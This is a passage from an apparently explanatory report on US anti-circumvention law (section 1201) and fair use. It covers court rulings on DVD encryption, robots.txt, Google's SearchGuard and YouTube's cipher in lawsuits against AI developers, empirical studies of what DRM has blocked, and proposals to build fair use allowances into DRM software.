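Pillard left room for people to challenge the law as applied to their own speech, so the ruling does not establish that the government may punish every teacher or film-maker who breaks a lock to make a fair use. Huang's own challenge of this kind had failed in 2022 because his device would have defeated the protection on nearly all digital video. Someone who only wanted to extract one clip might have a stronger case. Pillard expressed no opinion on the Federal Circuit's test, which the challengers had not relied on, but noted that no other appeals court had adopted it.

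### Copying by another method

Defenders of section 1201 argue that it restricts fair use less than it seems to. Newman wrote that fair use has never guaranteed copying by the user's "preferred technique". A student who wants part of a film can point a camcorder at the screen, and a critic has no right to take a film camera into a cinema to improve a review. Pillard suggested that a teacher could put the disc in the classroom player and fast-forward to the scene.

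This answers some complaints. The lecturer could show the two scenes one after the other, and a recording of the screen might be good enough for a lesson on where an editor cuts, but it would be much less useful for a lesson on colour or lighting. The comparison with the cinema is also imperfect, since the critic has bought only a seat and the lecturer owns the disc.

Other uses have no substitute for breaking the lock. The challengers in *Green* gave the example of a person with impaired vision who has to unlock an e-book before a computer can read it aloud. A security researcher can't examine locked software by filming a screen. Even where filming or screen capture works, users depend on a gap in the DRM system. The secure output that Schoen described would close part of that gap, and the argument that users can rely on substitutes gets weaker as such protection improves.

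### Locks and digital release

The second defence is that people have more films, music and books to use because owners can lock them. If the studios had refused to release films on disc, for example, the lecturer would have had no digital scene to copy. Pillard quotes a Senate committee's 1998 prediction that owners would hesitate to put works online without protection against "massive piracy". The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, says in *Section 1201* that the law has supported new ways of distributing works.

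The history of the DVD supports part of this argument. The studios waited for a lock before selling DVDs, but they started a year before Congress passed the Act and continued after the lock failed. By the end of 1999 DeCSS was on hundreds of websites, yet DVDs brought one studio about 35% of its worldwide film distribution revenue in 2000. When 321 Studios was decided in 2004, the keys were widely available online and many films came out only on DVD.

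Digital release therefore didn't require an unbreakable lock, though it may have required a law that kept unlocking programs out of shops and made copying inconvenient for most people. Nobody can test this by observing the same period without the Act. Even if the law did matter in this way, that better justifies banning the sale of unlocking tools than penalising a lecturer who uses one to make a fair-use copy.

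Defenders can reply that if fair users had a right to break locks, they would need programs to do it, and pirates could use the same programs. That is the strongest objection to a general fair use defence, and Huang's device illustrates it. But it doesn't explain why someone who already has the means to break a lock should be liable for making a fair copy.

### Permission every three years

Congress knew that the Act might block fair uses. It created a procedure, repeated every three years, for exempting particular kinds of use, rather than a general defence. Pillard argues that this can give users more confidence than fair use, because a film-maker with an exemption knows beforehand that breaking the lock is legal, while one who relies on fair use can't be sure what a court will later decide.

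That helps people whose use is on the list, but others may wait a long time. Green asked for a broader exemption for security research in the 2015 round and considered the result too narrow. He got what he needed in 2018. When he and Huang sued, the exemption for film clips covered makers of documentaries but not of dramas. A director who wanted to show real news footage in a drama about the September 11 attacks would have had no exemption, even if a court would have found the use fair. The 2021 rules covered such a film.

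An exemption also doesn't protect anyone from the tool bans. The 2021 rules allowed a schoolteacher to unlock a DVD for a short clip, but a company that sold the teacher a program designed for this would still have broken the law. Teachers who couldn't write such a program themselves would usually have had to use one supplied illegally.

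## Which barriers the law treats as locks

The bans in section 1201 apply only to barriers that count as locks. A DVD's encryption clearly does. Websites use many weaker barriers, such as checks that stop automated visitors, and copyright owners and platforms have recently asked American courts to treat these as locks too. If the courts agree, whoever puts up such a barrier would gain a legal claim that fair use might not defeat.

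### What "effectively controls access" means

The ban on breaking access locks covers a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a measure does this if people ordinarily have to apply information (such as a password), a process (such as decryption) or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumvention means avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure without that authority, including by descrambling or decrypting the work.

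The Supreme Court has never interpreted this definition, so trial judges rely on scattered lower-court rulings. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, reviewed those rulings in a lawsuit against Suno, a company whose AI generates music.

The law can treat a barrier as a lock even if it lets many people through. The company VidAngel decrypted film discs with third-party software and argued that the encryption didn't control access, because a licensed player could open the same discs. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2017, as Newman had rejected a similar one in Corley's case.

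However, someone who gets past a lock by the authorised method, but without permission, does not circumvent it. In a 2004 case, a company entered a website with someone else's password. The judge held that the company had not bypassed the lock, even though it lacked the permission it needed.

### Lexmark's printers

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) set the main limit on the test. Lexmark's printers exchanged a code with a chip in each toner cartridge, so only Lexmark's cartridges would work. Static Control sold chips that supplied the right code. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the copyrighted program inside the printer.

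The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory without encountering the code. The judges compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door.

The garage door ruling, from the same year, also protected a maker of compatible products, but it did so because there was no link to infringement. Static Control won because no barrier kept the printer's owner from the program. Other courts have adopted the *Lexmark* reasoning more readily. The appeals court in the World of Warcraft case followed it for the game code stored on players' own computers. In 2020 another appeals court applied it to a database of oil-drilling records. The owner's software needed a USB key in the laptop to query the database, but an open-source program could open it without one.

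*Lexmark* gives users little lasting protection, because a manufacturer can also block the means of access it had left open. Lexmark would have had a stronger claim if it had also encrypted the program in the printer's memory.

### Claims that avoid fair use

Copyright owners usually claim that AI developers infringed copyright by copying works to train their models. That claim fails if training is fair use, as the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held. In *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201*, Authors Alliance says owners have looked for other claims because of this risk. The group, which defends fair use for writers and researchers, warns that section 1201 could restrict AI training even if training is lawful. The legal publisher Chambers (2026) counted more than twenty lawsuits by May 2026 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data.

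Judges have decided most of these disputes on motions to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the judge to end a claim before trial. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so an owner who survives the motion has shown only that those facts, if proved, would amount to a violation. An owner who loses can sometimes rewrite the complaint and try again.

### A sign on the lawn

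Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and more than 40 other titles, sued OpenAI for scraping its websites. Most of its articles are free to read. Its barrier against scraping was robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should stay out of. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's scraping program had ignored the file.

In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's circumvention claim (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*). Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A program can disregard the file without applying any information or process. Stein added that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires doing something that disables the barrier. Ziff Davis's infringement claims continued.

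Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 ruling that treated a robots.txt file as a lock. Stein found that case different because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had enforced the file by blocking access to the pages. Whether a robots.txt file is a lock or only a request therefore depends on whether a machine enforces it.

Paywalls can fail the test for a similar reason. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) describes a July 2025 ruling on the news aggregator NewsBreak, whose bots stripped the paywall code from a newspaper's web pages. The server had sent the bots the full articles along with the code. The judge concluded that NewsBreak had used what it received in a way the publisher disliked, but had not broken in.

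### Google's check for bots

In July 2026, two courts ruled eleven days apart on Google's SearchGuard and reached different outcomes. Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results. When a query arrives from an unrecognised source, Google sends the browser a small computational challenge. A person's browser solves it without the person noticing, but programs that send queries on a massive scale usually can't.

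SerpApi sells automated access to Google's search results. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones and passed solved challenges to machines that hadn't solved them. Google put the traffic at hundreds of millions of requests a day, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. SerpApi replied that Google had built its own search engine by scraping the public internet.

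A federal judge in California dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July 2026. *dmca 1201*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Masnick and Dark Helmet, quotes the order at length. Many search results contain nothing that copyright protects, and the judge permanently dismissed the claims about those. Other results include images that Google licenses from their owners, but Google had not shown that the owners had authorised it to put the images behind SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* explains that a licence to display something does not by itself imply permission to restrict access to it.

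The judge let Google try again on the licensed images, but rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments. The judge ruled that anyone injured by a violation can sue, not just the copyright owner, and that SearchGuard doesn't have to target copyrighted material narrowly, as Search Engine Journal reports. On 10 August, Google filed a new complaint that dropped its claims about Shopping and Maps and alleged that its licensors had given permission. SerpApi has asked the court to dismiss the new complaint too, according to its *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*.

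Reddit did better in New York on 31 July, when a judge let its main circumvention claims proceed against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit had sued over extracts from its posts that SerpApi's tool collected from Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge allowed the claims because Reddit, unlike Google, had described terms in its licence that required Google to guard against unauthorised access.

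SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to pages that anyone could read. The judge compared it to a door that recognises faces and opens for residents but not for other visitors. The comparison fits the statutory definition well enough, since a program has to get past SearchGuard to reach the results. But a house is closed to most people, whereas anyone can read Google's results and SearchGuard blocks only machines. It can't distinguish a company that resells the results from a scholar who uses a program to study them.

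AI agents make these barriers harder to classify. In 2007 a court held that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate people from bots, was a lock because bots couldn't solve it. Chambers asks whether judges will still agree now that AI agents can solve CAPTCHAs more easily. An agent that solves the puzzle itself is arguably using the barrier as designed, like the company with the borrowed password. But the judge in Reddit's case accepted that imitating a human visitor could amount to circumvention.

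### Saving a YouTube video

Most of the AI lawsuits concern YouTube, where anyone can watch the videos for free but the ordinary player has no download button. Each video has two web addresses, one for the page that viewers see and one for the video file. YouTube scrambles part of the information that leads to the file with a *rolling cipher*, so called because YouTube periodically changes the scrambling method. Programs such as YT-DLP can get past the cipher and save the file.

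The main dispute is whether the cipher is an access lock or only a copy lock, which people may legally get past.

The oldest pending case involves Yout, a website that saves audio from YouTube videos. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, got many of Yout's pages removed from Google's search results. Yout sued in 2020 and asked a court to declare that it wasn't circumventing anything. In 2022 a judge in Connecticut dismissed the complaint, relying partly on YouTube's lack of a download button and partly on the fact that Yout's software altered a value in the request it sent to YouTube.

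The appeals court in New York heard Yout's appeal in February 2024 and still had not decided it more than two years later. Its ruling will bind trial judges in New York, who are hearing several of the AI cases.

The AI music companies Suno and Udio filed the *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) in the appeal. The brief formally supports neither side but favours Yout on the main question. In a passage that Authors Alliance quotes, the companies argue that Congress deliberately left people free to get past copy locks because some copying is fair use. The RIAA replied that watching a stream gives people access to a *performance* of a song, while the cipher controls access to the *work* itself, which is in the file.

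Record companies have also sued Suno and Udio for downloading songs from YouTube to train their models. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued in April, Hellerstein (2026) let the claim against Udio proceed but said the complaint didn't explain the cipher well enough to classify it. Udio can raise the question again once there is evidence.

In August 2026, Saylor let the record companies add a circumvention claim against Suno. He thought it reasonable to infer that YouTube's own player has to get through the cipher before it can play a song. If so, there is no unprotected way to reach the song, and *Lexmark* doesn't help Suno. Free viewing also doesn't settle whether the cipher is an access lock. On Suno's argument, Saylor wrote, a DVD's encryption would stop being an access lock if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

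That is a good answer to the claim that free access means no lock, but it leaves little of the freedom to bypass copy locks on streaming services. A service can make its player perform a hidden step before every video, and that step will look like an access lock even if its only purpose is to prevent copying. Copyright owners reply that one measure can both control access and prevent copying, as the appeals court said in VidAngel's case.

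Saylor did not find that Suno had broken the law. He noted that nobody had yet established how YT-DLP works. If it uses a key that YouTube issues, it may be opening the lock rather than bypassing it.

### The video makers' lawsuits

A group of YouTube creators, including Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions, has brought similar claims against several AI developers. On 19 August 2026, Snap became one of the first of these defendants to lose a motion to dismiss. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that the case concerns models that turn text or images into video.

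Other judges followed. In early October a California judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. On 9 October another judge let the case against Apple go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). By early November a New York judge had also refused to dismiss a suit against Runway, an AI video company, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

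OpenAI's motion to dismiss is still pending, with a hearing due on 17 December 2026. The creators allege that OpenAI trained its video model Sora using public datasets that list YouTube videos but don't contain them, so it had to fetch the files from YouTube. Their brief, Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), describes five barriers and OpenAI's answers.

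| Barrier | What it does, according to the creators | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Withholds the file until the player unscrambles a signature | A skilled user can find the file's address with an ordinary browser |
| Address blocking and rate limits | Slow down or cut off internet addresses that behave like bots | They only slowed requests |
| Short-lived links | Tie each file request to one viewing session | It used the session credentials as YouTube intended |
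| CAPTCHA | Tests visitors who behave suspiciously | It never met one for these creators' videos |
| Proof-of-origin tokens | Show that a request comes from an authorised player | They may not have existed at the time (it says this of all five) |

The judge in Snap's case found it plausible that all five barriers were access locks, and wrote that they may be "modest" but are "barriers nonetheless". The creators also cite the World of Warcraft ruling, in which the court required only "some degree of control" rather than a strong lock.

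Their weakest claim may be the one about address blocking. OpenAI cites the Copyright Office, which said in 2024 that switching internet addresses did not appear to circumvent an effective control. But the Office stressed that it had little evidence, and the judge in Reddit's case thought switching addresses could count as circumvention.

None of these rulings establishes that downloading a YouTube video is circumvention. They let the owners try to prove it.

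### Watching and downloading

Owners say that letting people watch a video doesn't license anyone to download millions of them. YouTube's terms allow viewing through its own service and give no right to use videos outside it. Even paying subscribers who save a video for offline viewing can play it only in YouTube's app. Ted Entertainment argues that if owners lost the protection of section 1201 by streaming their work for free, that would defeat Congress's aim of encouraging them to release work online.

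Reddit's case also involves the interests of the people who write the posts. Some of them discuss addiction, fertility or mental health, and Reddit lets them delete what they have written. The judge accepted that scrapers who get round Reddit's protections could undermine that choice.

Authors Alliance fears a "permission-first" world in which AI developers would have to ask to use each work. Developers need so many works, the group argues, that the cost of negotiating would destroy fair use. It supports exemptions for academic text and data mining, but most developers can't use them. It also cites a warning from GitHub, the code-sharing site, that the reasoning against Yout could threaten ad blockers, screen readers and tools that preserve videos as evidence of human rights abuses. Masnick and Dark Helmet object to toll booths on the open web that target AI companies but also shut out everyone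 else.

The owners are right that public viewing isn't permission to copy in bulk, but they could argue that in an infringement case, where the developer could answer with fair use. Section 1201 gives owners a way to win even if the copying was fair, and they can use it against much smaller copiers than OpenAI. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators, the defendant had allegedly downloaded clips for reaction and commentary videos. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the circumvention claim, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026). A critic who downloads a short clip to discuss it is in much the same position as the lecturer with the DVD.

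The rulings also give websites a reason to replace requests like robots.txt with technical barriers. Someone who copies a site's content despite its robots.txt file can argue fair use if the owner sues. If the site adds even a modest automatic check, the same person may be liable for getting past it, whatever their reason for copying.

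## What the locks have blocked in practice

Section 1201 lets copyright owners stop a great deal of lawful copying, but the evidence on how much they have actually stopped is patchy. It includes a few documented disputes, several surveys of people who say that a lock or the law got in their way, and some counts of lawsuits. Much of the rest comes from campaigners for and against the law.

### Film lecturers with VHS tapes

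In *Technological accommodation of conflicts between freedom of expression and DRM*, the Cambridge legal researcher Akester (2009) asked users whether DRM had stopped them from doing things that copyright law allowed. She wrote separate questionnaires for libraries, people with impaired sight, lecturers, students and private users, as well as for copyright owners and DRM developers. Her data, from 2007, include 26 industry interviews and questionnaires from 24 film-makers and 174 consumers.

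Akester writes in her own summary, *Freedom Of Expression Vs. DRM*, that DRM had left many permitted acts unaffected. Some people told her they had lost the benefit of an exception but could give no evidence of it. Others had a real problem, including the British Library and people who taught or studied film. The film lecturers had trouble extracting clips from locked discs. British law apparently let them compile clips for teaching but not get past a DVD's lock, so those who wanted to obey the law had to copy from VHS tapes, according to TechRadar's *UK study*.

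British law also gave these users a formal way to complain about a lock that blocked a permitted use. None of the users in Akester's study had tried it. Some found it too much trouble, and others had never heard of it. The number of complaints was therefore a poor measure of how often locks blocked permitted uses.

The study shows that DRM blocked some lawful uses in Britain, but it can't show what share of them were blocked. It is weakest on libraries, because Akester's summary doesn't give the number of works that DRM kept the British Library from copying or preserving. Nobody seems to have counted such works at libraries elsewhere.

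### Screen readers and locked e-books

Many blind people read e-books with a screen reader, a program that speaks the text aloud, and some locks keep the program from reaching the text. Cambridge University Libraries' *Accessing Resources* warns students that DRM can be incompatible with such software. In March 2020 the libraries adopted a policy of preferring e-books without DRM, partly to help disabled readers. A student who needs one particular book can't choose between suppliers as a large library often can.

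These sources show that the problem exists but not how big it is. *Crowdsourcing e-book accessibility information and the impact on staff development* describes a 2016 audit of e-books and reports that about one in ten students in British higher education has difficulty reading print. But the audit covered accessibility in general, and a screen reader may be unable to read a badly designed e-book even if it has no lock.

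### Security flaws that researchers left alone

In the best-known documented case, the Princeton computer scientist Felten and his team found weaknesses in technology for protecting music and planned to publish them. The recording industry's trade body and the technology's developer threatened to sue under section 1201, and the team withdrew a paper that a conference had accepted. Felten then asked a court to rule that he could publish. His opponents said they did not intend to sue, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether he could.

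In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tried to find out how common legal pressure on security researchers was. They first had two academics and two independent researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test the security of a product. They excluded 22 companies, mostly because they couldn't confirm that the request had arrived or because they had ended the exchange themselves. Of the remaining companies, 13 of the 33 approached by the academics gave permission, as did 2 of the 20 approached by the independent researchers. Most of the companies that agreed imposed conditions, and four wanted control over what the researchers published. About half the requests mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, but this made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

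The team then invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 gave usable answers. Of these, 38% agreed that they had avoided studying a particular target because of legal worries. Legal threats had reached 22%, but only two people had been sued. One respondent had kept quiet about a flaw for ten years. Others published anonymously, or responded to a threat by doing what they had been warned not to do.

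The percentages may be too high, because few people replied and those with a grievance had more reason to answer. They may also be too low, because a survey of active researchers misses anyone who gave up the work. They also don't isolate the effect of section 1201, because the questions covered every kind of legal risk.

In a newer study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) spoke to 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, and to eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that some researchers had abandoned projects or kept flaws secret. The risk they mentioned most was breach of contract, usually of a website's or product's terms of service, followed by the main American anti-hacking statute and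 then the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Some worried about the Act despite its exemption for security research.

This is consistent with Gizmodo's report that nearly half the researchers surveyed by CDT, a digital rights group, called the Act a significant risk, since researchers can consider a law a significant risk even if it isn't their main worry. It also means that repealing section 1201 would remove only part of the pressure on security research.

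### Two counts of lawsuits

Court records give firmer numbers but contain less information about lawful users. For *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, Asay (2024) searched a legal database in January 2022 for every opinion in which a federal court had applied section 1201. The search returned 337 cases. Excluding the many that only mentioned the law left 209 opinions from more than 23 years, 17 of them from appeals courts.

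Software was the subject of 97 opinions, while 57 concerned films and other audiovisual works. Only two concerned music, even though fear of music piracy had helped get the law passed. Plaintiffs won about 69% of the time, or 60% excluding cases where they sought a default judgment. Courts discussed fair use in about 11% of the opinions and the statute's own exceptions in about 7%. The exception for libraries came up once, in 2004.

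In *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from New York University's Engelberg Center, Weinberg (2026) counted lawsuits filed while the previous exemptions were in force. (He dates this period from October 2018 to October 2024 but elsewhere calls it three years.) He found 34 that included a claim for breaking an access lock. Only 12 of them had much to do with the law's purpose. Eight of those concerned expensive engineering software, mostly from one company, and four concerned photographs. All 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the owners could have sued without section 1201.

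Weinberg compares this with the work of getting exemptions. In the 2024 round, 96 organisations and individuals submitted more than 1,000 pages, and most of them sought permission to do things they already considered lawful. He estimates the submissions took thousands of hours, and argues that Congress should narrow or abolish the ban because it harms the public more than it benefits owners.

He makes a good case that owners rarely need the ban on breaking locks in court. But a law can also benefit owners by deterring people, and a count of lawsuits doesn't measure deterrence. His count also excludes suits brought only under the bans on supplying tools, and those bans may matter more to owners. Both counts stop before most of the YouTube lawsuits against AI developers, so they understate how much owners now use section 1201.

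### Breaking the lock anyway

The small number of lawsuits also suggests that people who break locks for lawful purposes rarely get into legal trouble. Weinberg's account of the 34 suits mentions no teacher, critic or librarian sued for unlocking a work to make fair use of it. Akester found a few film lecturers and students who had broken locks for their teaching or research. Programs for unlocking DVDs stayed easy to find long after the courts had banned them. Much fair use of locked works therefore probably survived because owners didn't enforce the law against it, although nobody has counted these uses either.

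This freedom mainly helps people who can find and run an unlocking program, and people whose copying nobody sees. A lecturer can unlock a disc unseen in the office, but a documentary maker shows the result to the public. Documentary makers' groups have asked the Copyright Office for an exemption in every round since 2010, which suggests that they didn't want to rely on copyright owners ignoring the copying.

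Owners sometimes sue over small-scale copying, as in the dispute between two YouTube creators over commentary clips. Asay found that 57% of the opinions named at least one individual as a defendant. The statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation, and courts have sometimes awarded tens of millions of dollars against people who never answered the claim.

### Music without locks

In the large market for music downloads, the record companies removed the locks themselves. EMI dropped DRM from its whole download catalogue in 2007, but the other three major companies didn't finish doing so until 2009. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap as a natural experiment. She took monthly sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's sales with the change for similar albums that other companies still sold with locks.

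Zhang found that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%. Sales of albums that had sold poorly rose 30%, while sales of bestsellers did not rise. She argues that people discovered lesser-known music when friends could share it with them. To test this, she looked at EMI artists who had also released albums with competing labels. After EMI removed its locks, these artists' less popular albums on other labels sold better too, although those albums were no more useful to buyers than before.

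The overall 10% could partly reflect something else that happened at EMI in 2007. The difference between its bestsellers and its other albums is more reliable, because both came from the same company. The study doesn't measure fair use, and some of the sharing was presumably infringement, but it shows that the locks reduced the companies' sales. Once the locks were gone, people who bought a song could copy an excerpt without having to break one.

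The result doesn't carry over to rental and streaming. Someone who buys a download is supposed to keep it, but a film rented for two days has to stop playing afterwards, or the customer has in effect bought it at the rental price. Locks make these cheaper, temporary kinds of access practical. Geist (2009) reports in *Cambridge Study on DRM and Freedom of Expression* that the copyright owners in Akester's study repeatedly described DRM as an enabler. They had an interest in saying so, and researchers can't test the claim with a comparison like Zhang's because no major streaming service has dropped its locks. Still, the claim is plausible, and Asay notes that listeners who had objected to locked downloads seem to accept locked streams, perhaps because streaming is cheap and offers so much music. Most listening now happens on such services, so a critic who wants an excerpt may face a lock again.

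### Why the rest is so hard to count

A count of lawsuits can't show whether lecturers who want a clip from a locked disc unlock it quietly, film the screen or give up, because none of these leads to a lawsuit. Asay faces this problem in explaining why there are so few court opinions. Few people may want to break locks, or the law may frighten off most of those who do. Exemptions and changes in how companies sell their work are probably also part of the explanation.

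Surveys can reach people who gave up only if they remember wanting to do something and know what stopped them. A student who has never had software that can copy film clips may not think of writing an essay that includes them. Weinberg acknowledges that his accounting can't include lawful uses that never happened.

The same gap affects the law because, as Erickson and Mulligan warned, courts can't extend fair use to copying that a lock has prevented. If people break the lock unnoticed, nobody sues. If an owner does sue under section 1201, the court will usually decide the case without weighing the four fair use factors, as in the RealNetworks case.

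Fair use doctrine kept developing for works that people could copy. An earlier study by Asay and two colleagues found 347 substantive fair use opinions between 1998 and early 2017, including 74 from appeals courts. But the doctrine lacks rulings on what people may do with locked works.

### How much was lost, and by whom

The evidence is strongest for people who need an exact copy and can't easily use a substitute. It is almost certain that locks made some film lecturers give up clips or use worse ones, and that they kept some blind readers from books they were entitled to read. The blind readers' loss is more serious, because filming the screen, a workaround for lecturers, doesn't help them. Nobody knows how many people either problem affected.

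Surveys and interviews by different teams have also established that legal fears stopped some security research. Section 1201 was probably responsible for a minority of those cases. There is much less evidence on library preservation, and it comes mainly from Akester's finding about one library.

People copying at home probably lost the least, because they could find unlocking programs and copyright owners had little reason to pursue them. The claim that DRM eroded fair use is therefore right about particular groups but unproven for the public as a whole. DRM probably also damaged the legal doctrine, because courts develop it by deciding cases and some cases never reached them. The size of that damage depends on how judges would have ruled.

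## Attempts to write fair use into software

One remedy for locks that block lawful copying is to design them to allow some of it. As an approximation of fair use, the software could always permit a fixed amount or kind of use, such as copying one minute from any film. A coded default like this applies whatever the user's purpose, and the user doesn't have to ask the publisher. The film lecturer, a critic or a student could all copy the 40-second scene straight away.

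### One generation of copies

Congress had already written two rules of this kind, which Burk and Cohen treat as precedents. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of music, to allow only one generation of copies. People could copy an album onto a tape for the car, but the recorder wouldn't copy that tape, so friends couldn't keep making perfect copies from each other's copies.

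Under the other rule, section 1201(k), copy-control technology for video cassette recorders must still let viewers tape broadcast television, and some cable programmes, to watch later. Congress thus required hardware to allow the use that the Supreme Court had excused in *Sony*.

Both rules rely on facts that a machine can detect, such as whether a tape is itself a copy. The rules also roughly follow what people were already doing at home. Burk and Cohen suggest that this behaviour may be a better measure of fair use than court rulings or negotiated limits. A default based on it would allow a great deal of unlicensed copying in total, but only a little by each person.

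### An agreed subset

Fox and LaMacchia (2003), two software architects at Microsoft, proposed adding "safe harbors" to DRM systems in general in *Encouraging recognition of fair uses in DRM systems*. These were subsets of fair use that the software would allow without the copyright owner's explicit permission. Fox and LaMacchia conceded that nobody could model the whole of fair use mathematically, but they recommended "a purely pragmatic engineering approach" (quoted in Yu, 2020, *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*). Engineers would define a useful subset of fair uses in a language that machines can check, then add it to the decision points of DRM systems.

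A company that built a copying allowance into its product risked a lawsuit for contributing to its customers' infringement. *Digital rights management and fair use by design*, the introduction to the set of articles that included Fox and LaMacchia's, explains that the proposal's safe harbour would protect technologists from such claims. It adds that one can read the proposal as a call for a mandate "of sorts". Some such pressure would probably be necessary, since a publisher that preferred to block all copying could otherwise choose a DRM system without the allowance.

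In *Fair Use Harbors*, the law professor Parchomovsky and his co-author Goldman propose something similar for the law itself. They argue that fair use has become so unpredictable that people can rarely rely on it with much confidence. They would define minimum levels of copying that always count as fair, while leaving people free to argue that a larger use was fair too.

Even a simple fair use allowance is hard to write into software. If the software lets a user copy one minute of film per request, the user can copy a two-hour film with 120 requests. To prevent this, the software has to record what each user has already copied. Felten (2003), in *A skeptical view of DRM and fair use*, found the same difficulty with backups. A backup is most useful if its owner can restore it on a new machine after the old one breaks, but pirates could also use a general tool for moving files between machines.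 A central record of who had restored what might solve the problem, but with some loss of privacy.

### What a fixed allowance misses

Designers can add special rules for cases that someone has thought of, but they can't foresee every use that a court would find fair. Burk and Cohen point out that some uses require the whole work. A researcher who wants to search a collection of songs for a musical theme has to copy all of them, and a programmer who decompiles a program to make another work with it has to copy the whole program, so a one-minute allowance helps neither. In other cases, an amount well under the allowance may be too much. The courts ruled against *The Nation* for printing 300 words of President Ford's memoirs.

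The machine also lacks most of the facts that a court would consider. A coded default ignores those facts, so an advertiser gets the same free minute as a critic. To allow teachers more copying, designers have to find some sign of teaching that the software can detect. Felten's example is a system that allows more copying on computers that are registered to schools or run the education version of a program. A school's marketing department could then copy more, but a scholar working at home could not.

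A rule fixed in software also doesn't keep up with changes in fair use doctrine. Von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, reports in *Fair Use and Digital Rights Management* that DRM vendors used to ask him to define fair use so that they could put it in their "business rules". He answered with the history of the Betamax. When the studios sued in 1976, most copyright scholars thought home taping was not fair use, since viewers copied whole programmes merely to watch them. A list of agreed fair uses drawn up that year would therefore have left out taping. The studios told the court that Sony should build in a sensor to detect a "no copy" signal in broadcasts, which would have stopped the taping before any court could rule on it.

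Section 1201(k) has the opposite weakness, because it protects a use that the Court had approved, but only on analogue video recorders, which people were about to stop using. Von Lohmann, writing as television went digital, asked what use a right to record analogue broadcasts would be once every broadcast was digital and locked.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

The most damaging objection to coded defaults comes from the history of the 1976 guidelines on classroom copying. Congress never enacted the guidelines, and their negotiators described the word limits as a minimum. Burk (2019), in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, writes that employers and professional societies nevertheless advised people to stay within the limits, which were easier to explain than the four factors. Copyright owners then began to cite the limits in lawsuits as the boundary of fair use. Some judges agreed, because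 the guidelines saved them the work of weighing the factors. Burk and Cohen call this tendency "deplorable" and cite five cases from 1980 to 1996.

In the 1990s, owners and users tried to negotiate similar limits for digital and multimedia works at the Conference on Fair Use. The talks collapsed, and Burk and Cohen blame the owners for insisting on minimal guidelines. This is a problem for Fox and LaMacchia's proposal, because their subset also has to be agreed on. If both sides expect a minimum to be treated as a maximum, owners have good reason to offer only a low figure, which users have good reason to reject.

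*Better DRM?*, a post on Harvard's blog network, calls the worry about minimums "silly", because laws that list fair uses usually state that the list is incomplete. The guidelines included such a statement, but it made little difference.

Enforcing a guideline with a lock would make matters worse, because it would turn the minimum into a maximum for everyone who didn't break the lock, even if courts still treated it as a minimum. A teacher who thinks it fair to hand out a 300-word poem can ignore a 250-word guideline and copy the poem, but a lock set at 250 words would prevent the copying.

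Under Burk and Cohen's plan, copyright owners could enforce their rights only if their digital locks included coded defaults for fair use. The law would state that users might be entitled to more than the defaults allowed, and people who needed more could get a key from a third party.

### Felten's judgement and today's models

A DRM system that could apply the four fair use factors itself would not need a fixed allowance. In 2003 Felten thought this was "far beyond today's state of the art" and might remain so permanently. He argued that even if a system had all the facts about a use, it would need far better artificial intelligence than anyone had. For example, the fourth factor requires reasoning about the economics of a particular market, which is difficult even for trained people.

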